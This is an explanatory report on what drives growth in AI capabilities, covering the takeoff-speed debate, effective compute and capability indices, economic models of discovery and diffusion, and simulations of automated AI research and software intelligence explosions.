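# What Drives Rapid Growth in AI Capabilities: Algorithmic Discovery, Scaling and Diffusion

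## The question and its terms

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from modest to transformative capability or economic effect. Researchers disagree about how abrupt takeoff will be and about what drives the growth leading up to it. Better methods, larger computing budgets and the spread of existing methods and products all contribute, and any of them could produce fast progress. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were already debating these questions on a blog in 2008. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with each invention building on the last.

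Much of the later writing on takeoff draws on "Takeoff speeds", a post that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published in February 2018. Christiano thought a continuous acceleration across the whole economy was more likely than a breakthrough within a small group that then pulls away from everyone else. He argued that a somewhat worse version of general AI would be easier to build and have almost as large an effect, so developers looking for profit would build and sell it first. He called takeoff "slow" if the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Even a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. Christiano named nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception to his argument. He gave less weight to the leap from chimpanzees to humans, because evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, whereas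 AI developers aim at usefulness all along.

Yudkowsky answered the post section by section in 2021. He argued that a technology with 95% of the necessary parts may have less than 10% of the effect, since chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have far less than a tenth of the human impact on the world. He compared AI that improves AI to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones and runs away if it leads to 1.001. He had taken a similar position in 2008, which *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes at length. He expected self-improvement to either peter out or explode, and thought it would be a coincidence if diminishing returns led to gradual growth instead. He also doubted that weaker AI could double world output at all, since regulation and institutional inertia would hold it back.

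The disagreement is about whether a technology becomes useful gradually as its components are developed. If it does, growth should come from many modest discoveries that spread widely as they arrive; otherwise, one discovery at one developer could outweigh all the rest. Christiano may have become less confident in a slow takeoff. According to a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), he now puts the chance of one, by his own definition, at 40%, though this is a second-hand report of a conversation.

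### Speed, continuity and economic effect

Some of the disagreement comes from conflating speed with continuity. Speed is how quickly capability grows, and continuity is whether it grows without sudden jumps. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, treats them as independent dimensions but notes that people often use "fast" and "discontinuous" interchangeably.

Progress can be fast without any jump. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%, and that significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year. Alexander, in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, compared this to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though every point is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away. A jump can also happen when the change around it is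 slow. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* cites heavier-than-air flight as a discontinuity and attributes it mostly to how few people were working on the problem, and partly to how little lies between gliding and flying. The Wright brothers went from gliding to flying within a few years, but aircraft then took decades to change how most people travelled.

AI capabilities can also improve without much economic effect. Yudkowsky gave the example of vaccine design, where cutting the design time from a day to an hour does little good if trials and approvals take most of the time. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model this possibility formally in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They separate the narrow capability that helps to improve algorithms from the broad capability on which output depends, and show that algorithms could improve at an accelerating rate without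 economic output doing the same.

A reader of the 2021 exchange objected that Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing past each other, since a continuous process can still produce an abrupt change. If a cook heats a pan of water steadily, its temperature climbs to the boiling point and stops there, and the extra energy goes into turning water to steam. The reader offered a simple model of AI progress in the same spirit. Let *a* be the quality of AI, *h* the speed at which humans improve it, and *r* the efficiency with which AI improves itself:

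da/dt = h + ra

While *a* is small, human work dominates and quality rises along a nearly straight line. Once *ra* outgrows *h*, growth becomes exponential. Anyone who extended the early line would be badly wrong, even though nothing in the equation jumps. A bend in a capability curve therefore does not by itself show that anyone made a discovery. Christiano agreed that this was the right kind of model, and added that he usually had in mind a shift from exponential to hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

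### Discovery, scaling and two kinds of diffusion

Algorithmic discovery means finding a new way to build or train AI systems that gets more capability from the same computation. Scaling means raising capability by using more computation, through larger models, more data or longer training. Both can advance the capability frontier, which is the best performance any AI system has reached by a given date.

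Diffusion between developers is the spread of a method or capability from the developer that had it first to others. It improves the capabilities of developers behind the frontier, but it advances the frontier only when someone combines a borrowed idea with something new. Formal models often leave out this process. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) studies whether developers with small budgets can catch up. It assumes that every gain in hardware and algorithms is available to all developers at once, and acknowledges that this is a simplification. If the leaders keep their methods to themselves, progress among smaller developers could slow substantially.

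Diffusion through the economy is the adoption of existing AI capabilities by firms, workers and households. Its effects appear in output and revenue, and it can continue for years after the most advanced systems have stopped improving.

A better mix of training data fits these definitions awkwardly. It can produce a stronger model for the same computation, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists data as an input separate from compute and algorithms. The broader term software progress covers all gains in training efficiency that do not come from more compute, whether they come from algorithms or data. A new rule for filtering web text is both software progress and a discovery, because others can copy the method, whereas a licence to use a publisher's archive is only software progress.

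A model that matches an older one with less computation is harder to classify. If a company matches a two-year-old frontier model with a tenth of the computation, the frontier has not moved. The company may have discovered a more efficient method, or learned one from a rival's publications, which would be diffusion between developers. It may also have used distillation, training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. In that case, the one-tenth figure leaves out the computation used to build the stronger model. An observer cannot tell which of these happened from the amount of computation alone.

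By contrast, when a firm starts using a two-year-old model, that is clearly diffusion through the economy. The firm's output may jump that month, and someone looking only at the output figures could mistake the jump for a new capability.

### Compute, effective compute and the capabilities index

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Its link to performance follows scaling laws, regularities that researchers have found by training models of many sizes. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) writes the basic law as

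L ∝ C^(−κ)

where *C* is compute, *L* is the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) and *κ* is a small positive number. Returns diminish steeply. With an exponent of 0.05, chosen here for illustration, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Progress has continued anyway, the paper argues, because engineers keep finding cheaper ways to supply the computation, through better hardware, algorithms and systems. The pace then depends on how often efficiency doubles as well as on the exponent.

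Researchers need a common unit to compare a new method with extra computation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) proposes the compute-equivalent gain for improvements that developers add after the main training run. To calculate it, researchers estimate how much training compute a model without the improvement would need to match the improved model's performance, then divide by the compute originally used. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would have needed 3 × 10^24 to do equally well without the new method, the gain is 3. Often the data allow only a lower bound, which researchers get by finding a model with the improvement that outperforms a larger model without it. The same idea applies to training methods.

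Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of the methods used. A method with a gain of 3, used with 10 times the compute, gives 30 times the effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from better hardware, higher hardware spending and more efficient algorithms to estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which it calls conservative. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold. Together, these figures imply that effective compute grows 10- to 30-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms would then account for 30% to 53% of that growth, so the uncertainty about algorithmic efficiency is enough to change whether algorithms or training compute appears to contribute more.

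While effective compute describes the inputs to a model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is a common measure of the resulting capabilities. A single benchmark becomes less able to distinguish between models as they approach full marks, which makes it hard to compare systems released years apart. The ECI combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is using models tested on several of them, much as a school could compare two exams using the results of pupils who sat both. A model that does well on harder benchmarks gets a higher score.

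The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, so a steeper slope over time indicates faster progress. The index has weaknesses, because developers can tune their models to popular benchmarks, a highly specialised model may score low despite being excellent in its field, and old scores shift slightly as new results come in. It measures capability through performance on tests and does not directly measure economic effect.

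Cunningham and colleagues compare ECI scores with training compute across models and find that scores rise by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or roughly 15 points for every tenfold increase. At that rate, the 30-fold rise in the example would add about 22 points, 15 from the extra compute and 7 from the better method. The 7-point figure depends on their assumption that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect on capability as doubling compute. They note that this assumption fails if some methods help more at larger scale.

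### What a decomposition would have to show

Splitting 22 points into 15 and 7 is a simple example of a decomposition. For a decomposition to explain growth in AI capabilities, its components should be separately measurable and add up to the total, and each should stay the same size if another were held fixed.

Even discovery and scaling are hard to measure separately. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, describes two ways to measure algorithmic progress: hold capability fixed and see how much less compute later models need, or hold compute fixed and see how much capability rises. Both compare released models, which differ in many ways at once. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that an observed efficiency gain could come from better algorithms, better data or more training compute. It adds that more efficient training need not raise the best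 score, since the compute needed to score 50% on a benchmark could fall every year while the best score stays at 75%. Effective compute has no term for diffusion, whether to rivals or to users, so measuring diffusion requires other records, such as the dates on which rivals matched a leader or the number of firms using a product.

Contributions are easy to add up when each factor is constant. Multiplying by 3 and by 10 gives 30 in either order, and the logarithms sum exactly. Suppose instead that the method has a gain of 3 at the original scale and 6 at ten times the compute. The total gain is now 60-fold, and the method's share depends on the order of the calculation. The method contributes a factor of 3 (27% of the total on a logarithmic scale) if it is counted before the extra compute, and a factor of 6 (44%) if it is counted afterwards. The data cannot determine which order is right,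 because the additional gain belongs to the method and the compute jointly.

Whether a component would keep its size if another changed is a counterfactual question. Economists often express this as an elasticity, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. For AI, the question is how much algorithmic progress there would have been if computing budgets had stopped growing. The answer may be much less than the usual estimates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that rising compute, more than a steady flow of new ideas, may explain most of the measured gains, because the most important methods help mainly at large scale.

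Scaling may depend on diffusion in a similar way. Customers' spending on existing products helps pay for the next round of computation, so slower adoption could mean smaller training runs a few years later. The link is weak for now because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, outside investment covers most of the AI companies' spending. Adoption may therefore first affect how much investors are willing to put in.

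## Models that keep discovery and diffusion apart

The simplest way to split growth into components is to assume that discovery moves a frontier and practice follows behind it. Economists built models of this kind decades before anyone applied them to AI. In these models, adoption does not affect discovery, so a modeler can change the speed of one process while holding the other fixed.

### The frontier and the gap behind it

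Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, studied how education contributes to growth. Better-educated American farmers tended to adopt productive innovations earlier, and Nelson and Phelps suggested that education helped these farmers tell promising techniques from unpromising ones. A less educated farmer was prudent to wait until others had succeeded with a technique. They conceded that some of the correlation might be spurious, since prosperous and progressive families could afford more schooling.

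Their model has two levels of technology. The frontier, *T*, is the level that practice would reach if new techniques spread instantly, and *A* is the level in actual use. The frontier grows at a constant rate *g* for reasons outside the model. Nelson and Phelps first tried letting practice trail the frontier by a fixed number of years, with a shorter delay where people were better educated. They found this unsatisfactory, because the delay ought to depend on how profitable the unused techniques are. They then made the speed of improvement proportional to the gap:

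dA/dt = φ(T − A)

Here *φ* is the rate of uptake, which rises with education. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of practice, φ(T − A)/A. When the gap is wide, practice grows faster than the frontier and the gap narrows. When it is narrow, practice grows more slowly and the gap widens. The two forces balance once practice grows at exactly *g*, which leaves a lasting gap of

(T − A)/A = g/φ

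Suppose the frontier grows by 10% a year and *φ* is 0.2. The gap is then 50%, meaning the frontier is one and a half times as high as practice, which lags it by about four years. If *φ* doubles to 0.4, the gap eventually shrinks to 25%. Practice rises from 67% of the frontier to 80%, which puts it 20% above its old path with no extra discovery. Growth in practice jumps from 10% to 20% a year when *φ* doubles, then falls to about 16% after one year, 13% after two and below 11% after five.

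In the long run, discovery alone sets the growth rate, while the speed of adoption sets how far practice lags behind the frontier. But the gain from faster adoption also depends on the pace of discovery. If the frontier grew by only 1% a year, the same doubling of *φ* would raise practice by about 2.4% instead of 20%, because there would be little backlog to work through. Nelson and Phelps made a similar point about education, whose return is higher when technology is advancing quickly. Faster adoption of AI should likewise contribute less if discovery slows down.

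The equation can describe either kind of diffusion. *T* could stand for the best AI system and *A* for the systems that firms use, or *T* for the leading developer's methods and *A* for those of a typical rival, presumably with a higher *φ*. But the equation has no separate term for scaling, so the frontier rises in the same way whether researchers find a better method or a company pays for a larger training run. Nelson and Phelps called their models partial and "excessively simple", and did not explain the growth of the frontier.

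### Adoption curves

In the Nelson and Phelps equation, a single discovery has its greatest effect on growth as soon as it arrives, when the gap is widest. Real technologies often start more slowly. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) studied how American farmers took up hybrid seed. He fitted a logistic curve to adoption in each state and crop-reporting district. This S-shaped curve rises slowly at first, speeds up and then levels off. He could summarise each area by the date adoption began, its speed and its final level. Griliches (1960) reported the same shape for combines, corn pickers and other farm machines, and similar patterns in doctors' use of new drugs.

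Imitation is one explanation for the shape. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed an equation that treats it explicitly:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

*F* is the share of eventual users who have already adopted a product, *p* is the rate at which people adopt it on their own initiative, and *q* is the strength of imitation. With illustrative values of *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.4 a year, adoption starts at a rate of 1% of the market a year. Early users then influence others, and the rate peaks after nine years at about 10.5% of the market a year, when just under half have adopted. It then falls because fewer people are left to persuade. Adoption becomes about ten times faster over those nine years even though the product has not changed. If people adopt AI in this way, a model could have its biggest effect on output long after its release, and anyone who attributed that effect to the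 same year's research would be mistaken.

It is not always clear what counts as adoption rather than invention. Breeders had to develop hybrid corn separately for different growing regions, so when farmers could start adopting it depended partly on when someone bred a variety suited to their area. National figures show this as the diffusion of one invention, but it involved a good deal of local invention. AI adds a further difficulty because it keeps improving while people are adopting it. More firms may decide to use AI as models improve, which would raise the final level of adoption above what a curve fitted to the early data predicts.

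### Discoveries that arrive at random

*A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (Aghion and Howitt, 1990) has the frontier advance in steps, rather than smoothly as in Nelson and Phelps's model. Firms do research to make the next innovation, and the winner earns profits until another firm's innovation makes its product obsolete. Nobody knows when the next innovation will come, so the logarithm of national output follows a random walk with drift, which means it rises on average but unpredictably. The average growth rate depends on the size and likelihood of innovations and on how much market power innovators have. Firms may do too much research, because an innovator ignores the profits that its rivals lose.

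If discoveries arrive at random, some will arrive close together by luck. If a field makes one major discovery every two years on average, with the same chance of a discovery at every moment, the probability of three or more in a given two-year period is about 8%. Over 20 years, the probability that at least one of the ten two-year periods contains three or more is about 57%. A historian could easily attribute that cluster to better researchers or better funding, even though the underlying rate never changed.

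How a discovery affects total growth also depends on who can use it. *A Theory of Growth and Volatility at the Aggregate and Firm Level* (2006) separates innovations that belong to one firm from general innovations that many firms can adopt freely. Firm-specific innovations mainly drive the ups and downs of individual firms, while variation in the whole economy's growth comes mostly from the rate at which general innovations arrive. By analogy, a training method that one AI developer keeps secret would put that company ahead, whereas a published method could help many developers advance at about the same time. Simultaneous progress at several companies may therefore come from one discovery that they all adopted.

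### Counting breakthroughs in AI

The Median Group tried to forecast AI by counting discoveries. It listed major technical insights from the field's history and built an interactive model around them. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* quotes the group's definition of an insight as a fundamental advance in understanding that improves capability without using more resources, which is close to algorithmic discovery. It wanted to separate such advances from the effects of more computing power, and argued that allocating computing power more precisely would not be enough to keep AI advancing.

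Epoch AI's review of AI forecasts describes how the Median Group counted discoveries that it judged at least as significant as the LSTM, a neural network design for handling sequences such as text, and fitted a straight line to their number since 1945. A user of the model then guesses what fraction of the necessary insights researchers have already found. A user who thinks that the first 75 years produced half of them should expect the rest to take another 75 years, or 675 years if the guess is a tenth. Users who do not want to guess can choose a Pareto distribution, which leaves a substantial probability that the number of insights required is very large.

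In Epoch AI's review, the model gives a 4% chance of transformative or general AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median date after the year 3000. When Epoch AI's staff divided their confidence among five forecasting models, they gave this one 0.03 out of 1 and gave 0.50 to a model based on the computation needed to match biological intelligence. One weakness is the straight line, which is too optimistic if researchers have already found the easiest insights, and too pessimistic if more research spending speeds up discovery.

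Counting also gives every insight the same weight once it passes the threshold, although one method might save a tenth of the computation and another nine-tenths. It also leaves no way for capability to rise through scaling alone, which is a serious limitation when training compute is growing so quickly. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast based on biological anchors handled both problems differently. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts that Cotra measured progress in effective compute, so an insight counts for as much as the computation it saves. However, this approach combines individual discoveries into a single trend and no longer represents them separately.

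### The same discoveries at two speeds

Lists of breakthroughs and random walks leave out how long people take to use each discovery. A simple illustrative model, constructed for this report and not fitted to any data, combines random arrival with gradual uptake. Discoveries of equal size *s* arrive at random at an average rate of *μ* a year. Users take up each one at rate *λ*, so *t* years after its arrival it adds sλe^(−λt) to the growth rate. Its total contribution is *s*, however slow the uptake.

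Average growth is therefore μs, and *λ* drops out. The speed of uptake affects only how uneven growth is. The variance of the growth rate is μs²λ/2, and dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives

√(λ/2μ)

In this example, one discovery arrives every two years on average (*μ* = 0.5), and each eventually raises productivity by about 22% (*s* = 0.2 in logarithms). The table compares rapid uptake, such as when a developer builds a new method into its next model within months, with slow uptake across an economy.

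| | Rapid uptake (*λ* = 2 a year) | Slow uptake (*λ* = 0.1 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Time for half the effect to appear | 4 months | 7 years |
| Immediate boost to annual growth from one discovery | 40 points | 2 points |
| Average annual growth | 10% | 10% |
| Standard deviation of growth | 14 points | 3.2 points |
| Standard deviation divided by mean | 1.4 | 0.32 |

When users adopt discoveries quickly, growth comes in bursts separated by long quiet periods. When adoption is slow, users are still absorbing about five earlier discoveries when the next one arrives, so its effect blends with the effects of the earlier ones. The same discoveries therefore look like a series of breakthroughs at the frontier and like steady growth in the economy.

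The numbers depend on the simplifications. If statisticians recorded growth only once a year, the ratio for rapid uptake would fall from 1.4 to about 1.1, because some bursts would be over within the year. Discoveries of unequal size would make growth more uneven, and S-shaped adoption would delay the response.

Some AI forecasts also time discovery and diffusion separately. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives even odds that AI will take less than four years to go from handling 90% of knowledge-work jobs to clearly surpassing the most brilliant people in 90% of fields. It expects human-range AI to take longer than that to spread through the economy. In most of the futures it considers likely, superhuman systems therefore arrive while firms are still adopting earlier ones. If so, growth would continue for years even if research stopped completely at that point.

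### Why a growth curve has several explanations

Growth in these models can speed up because several discoveries cluster together, because one discovery is unusually large, or because users adopt a backlog of existing discoveries faster. Each of these could double growth from 10% to 20% in the slow-uptake economy. Five extra discoveries in quick succession would be enough, since each adds 2 percentage points, and so would a single discovery five times the usual size. Faster adoption would have the same effect without any extra discoveries if *λ* doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 while the backlog was at its average level.

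The cluster and the single large discovery produce exactly the same curve from then on. Faster adoption gives a boost that fades sooner, but the expected difference in annual growth never exceeds 2.5 points, less than the ordinary random variation of 3.2 points. Eventual productivity differs more, with the extra discoveries multiplying it by about 2.7 and faster adoption by about 1.65. But most of that difference takes a decade or more to appear, and by then other discoveries will have arrived.

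More precise measurement of growth would not solve the problem. The Nelson and Phelps equation can be rearranged as

T = A + (dA/dt)/φ

An observer who sees only practice, *A*, can assume a value for *φ* and calculate a frontier that fits the data perfectly. In the earlier example, *φ* doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 while the frontier kept growing by 10% a year. An observer who believed that *φ* had stayed at 0.2 could still reproduce the growth curve exactly, but would wrongly conclude that the frontier had suddenly jumped by a third and then grown unusually slowly for a few years.

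To choose between the explanations, researchers need evidence about the frontier or about adoption that does not come from the growth curve. Test scores of the best systems, the dates when developers introduced new methods and the share of firms using AI could all help. Frontier scores are ambiguous, though, because a leading developer may improve its model by spending more on computation or by drawing on its own backlog of unused methods that other researchers published years before.

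### The separability assumption

All of these calculations of faster uptake rest on the assumption that adoption does not affect discovery. In Nelson and Phelps's model, the frontier grows at rate *g* regardless of the technology in use, and in the two-speed illustration, changing *λ* does not change *μ*. Looking back on the hybrid corn study, Griliches wrote that his logistic curve had treated time as "essentially exogenous". Adoption rose with time, and the curve included no economic cause for the rise. He noted that theories of technological change in that period treated time the same way.

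Even a small feedback from adoption to discovery would undermine the result that faster adoption gives only a temporary boost. Suppose that doubling *φ* from 0.2 to 0.4 also raised the frontier's growth from 10% to 11% a year, perhaps because more customers meant more money for research. Within about two decades, the extra discovery would add as much as the original one-off gain of 20%, and its contribution would keep growing. An analyst who assumed separability would credit that contribution entirely to research, even though faster adoption had caused the extra research.

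Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti (2021), in *Reconciling Models of Diffusion and Innovation*, drop the assumption. Each firm in their theory chooses whether to innovate, adopt a better existing technology or keep its current one. Adoption is costly, so firms making similar goods use technologies of different quality at the same time. Innovation widens the distribution of productivity by moving the best firms ahead, and adoption narrows it by raising those behind. In the long run the economy grows at the rate at which innovators advance the frontier, much as in the older models, but that rate depends partly on the conditions for adoption. If adopters must pay for a licence, wider adoption increases the reward for innovating. Even without licences, the option to adopt another firm's technology later affects a firm's decision whether to innovate now.

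AI developers face a comparable choice between doing their own research and copying a rival's. Easier copying helps those behind, but it may also weaken the leader's incentive to fund the next discovery. But if the leader can charge for access, diffusion helps fund research. It is therefore uncertain whether diffusion speeds up or slows down discovery, and by how much.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, includes this kind of feedback in a model of two economies competing in advanced AI. One equation tracks the gap in the quality of their technology, and another tracks the gap in how widely they have deployed it. Better technology encourages deployment, and experience from deployment improves technology. In the technology equation, a coefficient *β* multiplies the deployment gap. If *β* were zero, technology would develop independently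 of deployment, and deployment would follow technology, as in the older models. If *β* is positive, an economy that deploys AI more widely also gains an advantage in developing it, even if both start with equally good technology.

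## Models in which the three feed each other

Sytsma's coefficient covers one of several ways that using AI contributes to inventing it. Developers buy computation with revenue from sales and money from investors who expect future sales. They use much of that computation for experiments that lead to new methods, and the resulting AI systems do some of the next round of research.

Scaling and discovery are hard to separate in such a system, partly because they use the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly shape a public product. More compute therefore leads to more discoveries as well as larger models, even if the number of researchers stays the same.

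Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of a loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. If 1% better algorithms make AI 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capable AI speeds up algorithmic discovery by 1.2%, the loop has a strength of 0.6. They adjust for how quickly new ideas become harder to find, then add the strengths of the different loops. If the total exceeds 1, progress accelerates without any outside increase in researchers or money. This research loop would fade on its own, and so would a loop through revenue and chips with a strength of 0.5, but together they total 1.1, so progress accelerates. Removing either loop would stop the acceleration, so there is no correct way to divide the credit between them.

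Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop. A better training method can be used in the next experiment almost immediately, whereas extra revenue first has to be spent on building data centres.

### The Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, forecasts a three-year takeoff using a simulation that contains all of these loops. The report treats takeoff as a distance that AI developers have to cross at some speed.

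The distance is between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it. They do not have to make the changes, so the three years exclude much of the diffusion through the economy. Davidson's best guess was that training the second kind of AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first. He had only weak evidence from biology and machine learning, and thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

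The speed is the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run, which depends on software efficiency, computation per dollar and spending.

Davidson first made a rough calculation that assumes investment keeps rising but AI does no research. Effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first. Growth slows to about 2.5-fold a year once the largest training run uses such a large share of the world's AI chips that developers can no longer increase that share. At an average of about 3.2-fold a year, crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes eight years.

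The full model, set out in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, replaces these rates with three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each function combines capital, labour and effective compute, and AI performs a growing share of the tasks. The functions have a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), meaning that a single number sets how easily one input can replace another. When replacement is difficult, the tasks that AI cannot yet do limit total output.

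In each period of the simulation, research makes hardware and software more efficient, while economic output pays for more capital and chips. Developers can then carry out a larger training run, which increases the share of tasks AI can perform, and all three functions produce more in the next period.

With Davidson's best-guess inputs and no automation by AI, takeoff lasts 12 years in the full model, which includes some bottlenecks that the rough calculation ignored. Automation cuts this to five. Davidson then ran the model many times with randomly drawn assumptions. The median takeoff fell to about four years, because the gap leading up to human-level AI cannot be enormous if such AI is relatively easy to train. It fell to about three when he allowed for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work. The middle 80% of runs gave between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The separate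 description of the model reports a median of 3.6 years, so the figure depends on the version.

The drop from 12 years to five is the closest the model comes to measuring feedback. But it does not isolate the effect of discovery, because automation simultaneously speeds up software research, chip research and the economic growth that pays for chips.

Davidson noted that the model treats every discovery as a reduction in the compute needed, so it cannot represent a new approach that does something 2020 methods could not have done with any amount of compute. He also noted that it omits data and the delays between developing and deploying AI. He adjusted for these limitations by judgement, keeping his median at three years but widening the range to a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

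### Investment that responds to returns

In Davidson's model, the user sets how fast human investment rises. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) instead calculates investment by modelling a social planner who divides the economy's output each year among consumption, chips and data centres, hardware and software research, and ordinary capital. The planner maximises the total value of households' consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption.

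The model has three modules. The first turns investment into effective compute. In the second, training and running AI on this compute determines which tasks AI can automate and how much work it does on each. The third combines AI, human labour and capital to produce output, part of which the planner reinvests. If AI looks likely to automate valuable work, the planner invests more in both chips and research.

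Scaling and discovery rise together in GATE because they have a common cause. An analyst who looked only at the data might conclude that chips had produced the discoveries, or that discoveries had attracted the money for chips. The order of events could also mislead the analyst. In the basic version, the planner foresees the future perfectly, so investment can rise before the output that justifies it. Expected adoption would then be driving the growth in compute, even though the compute came before the adoption.

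Adjustment costs make it more expensive to expand computing equipment and other capital quickly than gradually, so the planner does not build everything at once. In a common textbook version, the extra cost per year rises with the square of the rate of construction, so adding a given amount of capacity in one year instead of two doubles the total extra cost. The planner will pay this if AI's returns are high enough and will otherwise spread the work out. A sudden discovery therefore leads to a gradual increase in computing capacity.

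Two optional additions make the planner more like real investors. In the first, the planner lacks perfect foresight: it is uncertain how much computation automation requires and learns from results along the way. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to discourage investment and slow automation. The second lets users assume that investors ignore part of research's benefit to society, which is one way to represent the weaker incentive to do research when rivals can copy the results.

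GATE models investment by a single planner, but competing companies could invest more or less than that planner would. Like the Full Takeoff Model, it leaves out data and reduces all algorithmic progress to a single number, so it cannot account for methods that help more at one scale than at another.

### When software progress speeds itself up

Both simulations have too many moving parts to show why growth accelerates. A simpler model holds computing hardware fixed and looks only at software. Let *S* be software efficiency, S' its rate of increase and *R* the amount of research input:

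S'/S = k·R^λ·S^(−β)

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency, and *k* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much progress increases with research input. It is 1 if doubling the input doubles progress, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how much harder it gets to find improvements as software gets better.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *R* is proportional to *S*. Replacing *R* with *S* and folding the constant of proportionality into *k* gives

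S'/S = k·S^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as *S* rises if *λ* is greater than *β*, or equivalently if the returns to software research, r = λ/β, are greater than 1. The effect of adding researchers then outweighs the increasing difficulty of the work.

When *λ* is 1, the ratio *r* is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. When software efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research input. Researchers can therefore estimate *r* from historical data before AI automates research.

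With *λ* equal to 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes six months.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in time from one doubling to the next | 19% longer | None | 11% shorter |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 28 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 12 years | 5 years | 3 years |

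Small differences in *r* have large effects over ten doublings, but progress can be very fast for a time even if *r* does not exceed 1. A report from the research organisation Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), argues that soon after AI can automate AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. Suppose that r = 0.8, λ = 1 and software efficiency has been doubling every six months when automation multiplies research input by ten. Growth immediately becomes ten times faster, then slows, returning to its old rate after about 2.6 years. By then, software efficiency has risen 10,000-fold, compared with about 37-fold if growth had stayed at the old rate. An observer during this period could easily mistake the temporary speed-up for a self-sustaining acceleration.

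When r = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about four and a half years. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth of this kind is harder to achieve than economic models suggest, because the time between one AI system and the improved system it helps to build must fall rapidly towards zero. In the example, the 17th doubling takes less than a month, while training a new generation of AI can take several months. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but it could not follow the equation indefinitely unless training runs kept getting shorter.

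### Whether compute limits discovery

The weakest step in the derivation is the assumption that research input rises in proportion to software efficiency. If efficiency doubled, a company could run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, but they would also need chips to test their ideas. This matters less if better thinking can replace experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) treats research input as a combination of compute and cognitive labour. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one replaces the other. If *σ* is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of compute by choosing experiments more carefully or running them on a smaller scale. If it is below 1, ideas eventually need tests that use a lot of compute, and extra researchers have to wait for chips.

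With hardware fixed, the condition for software progress to accelerate without limit depends on *σ*. When *σ* is above 1, *r* only has to exceed 1, as in the simple model. When *σ* is exactly 1, *r* has to exceed 1/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the weight of compute in research, so the threshold is 2 if compute and labour have equal weight. When *σ* is below 1, ideas have to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since it would allow such acceleration even with a fixed number of human researchers and no help from AI.

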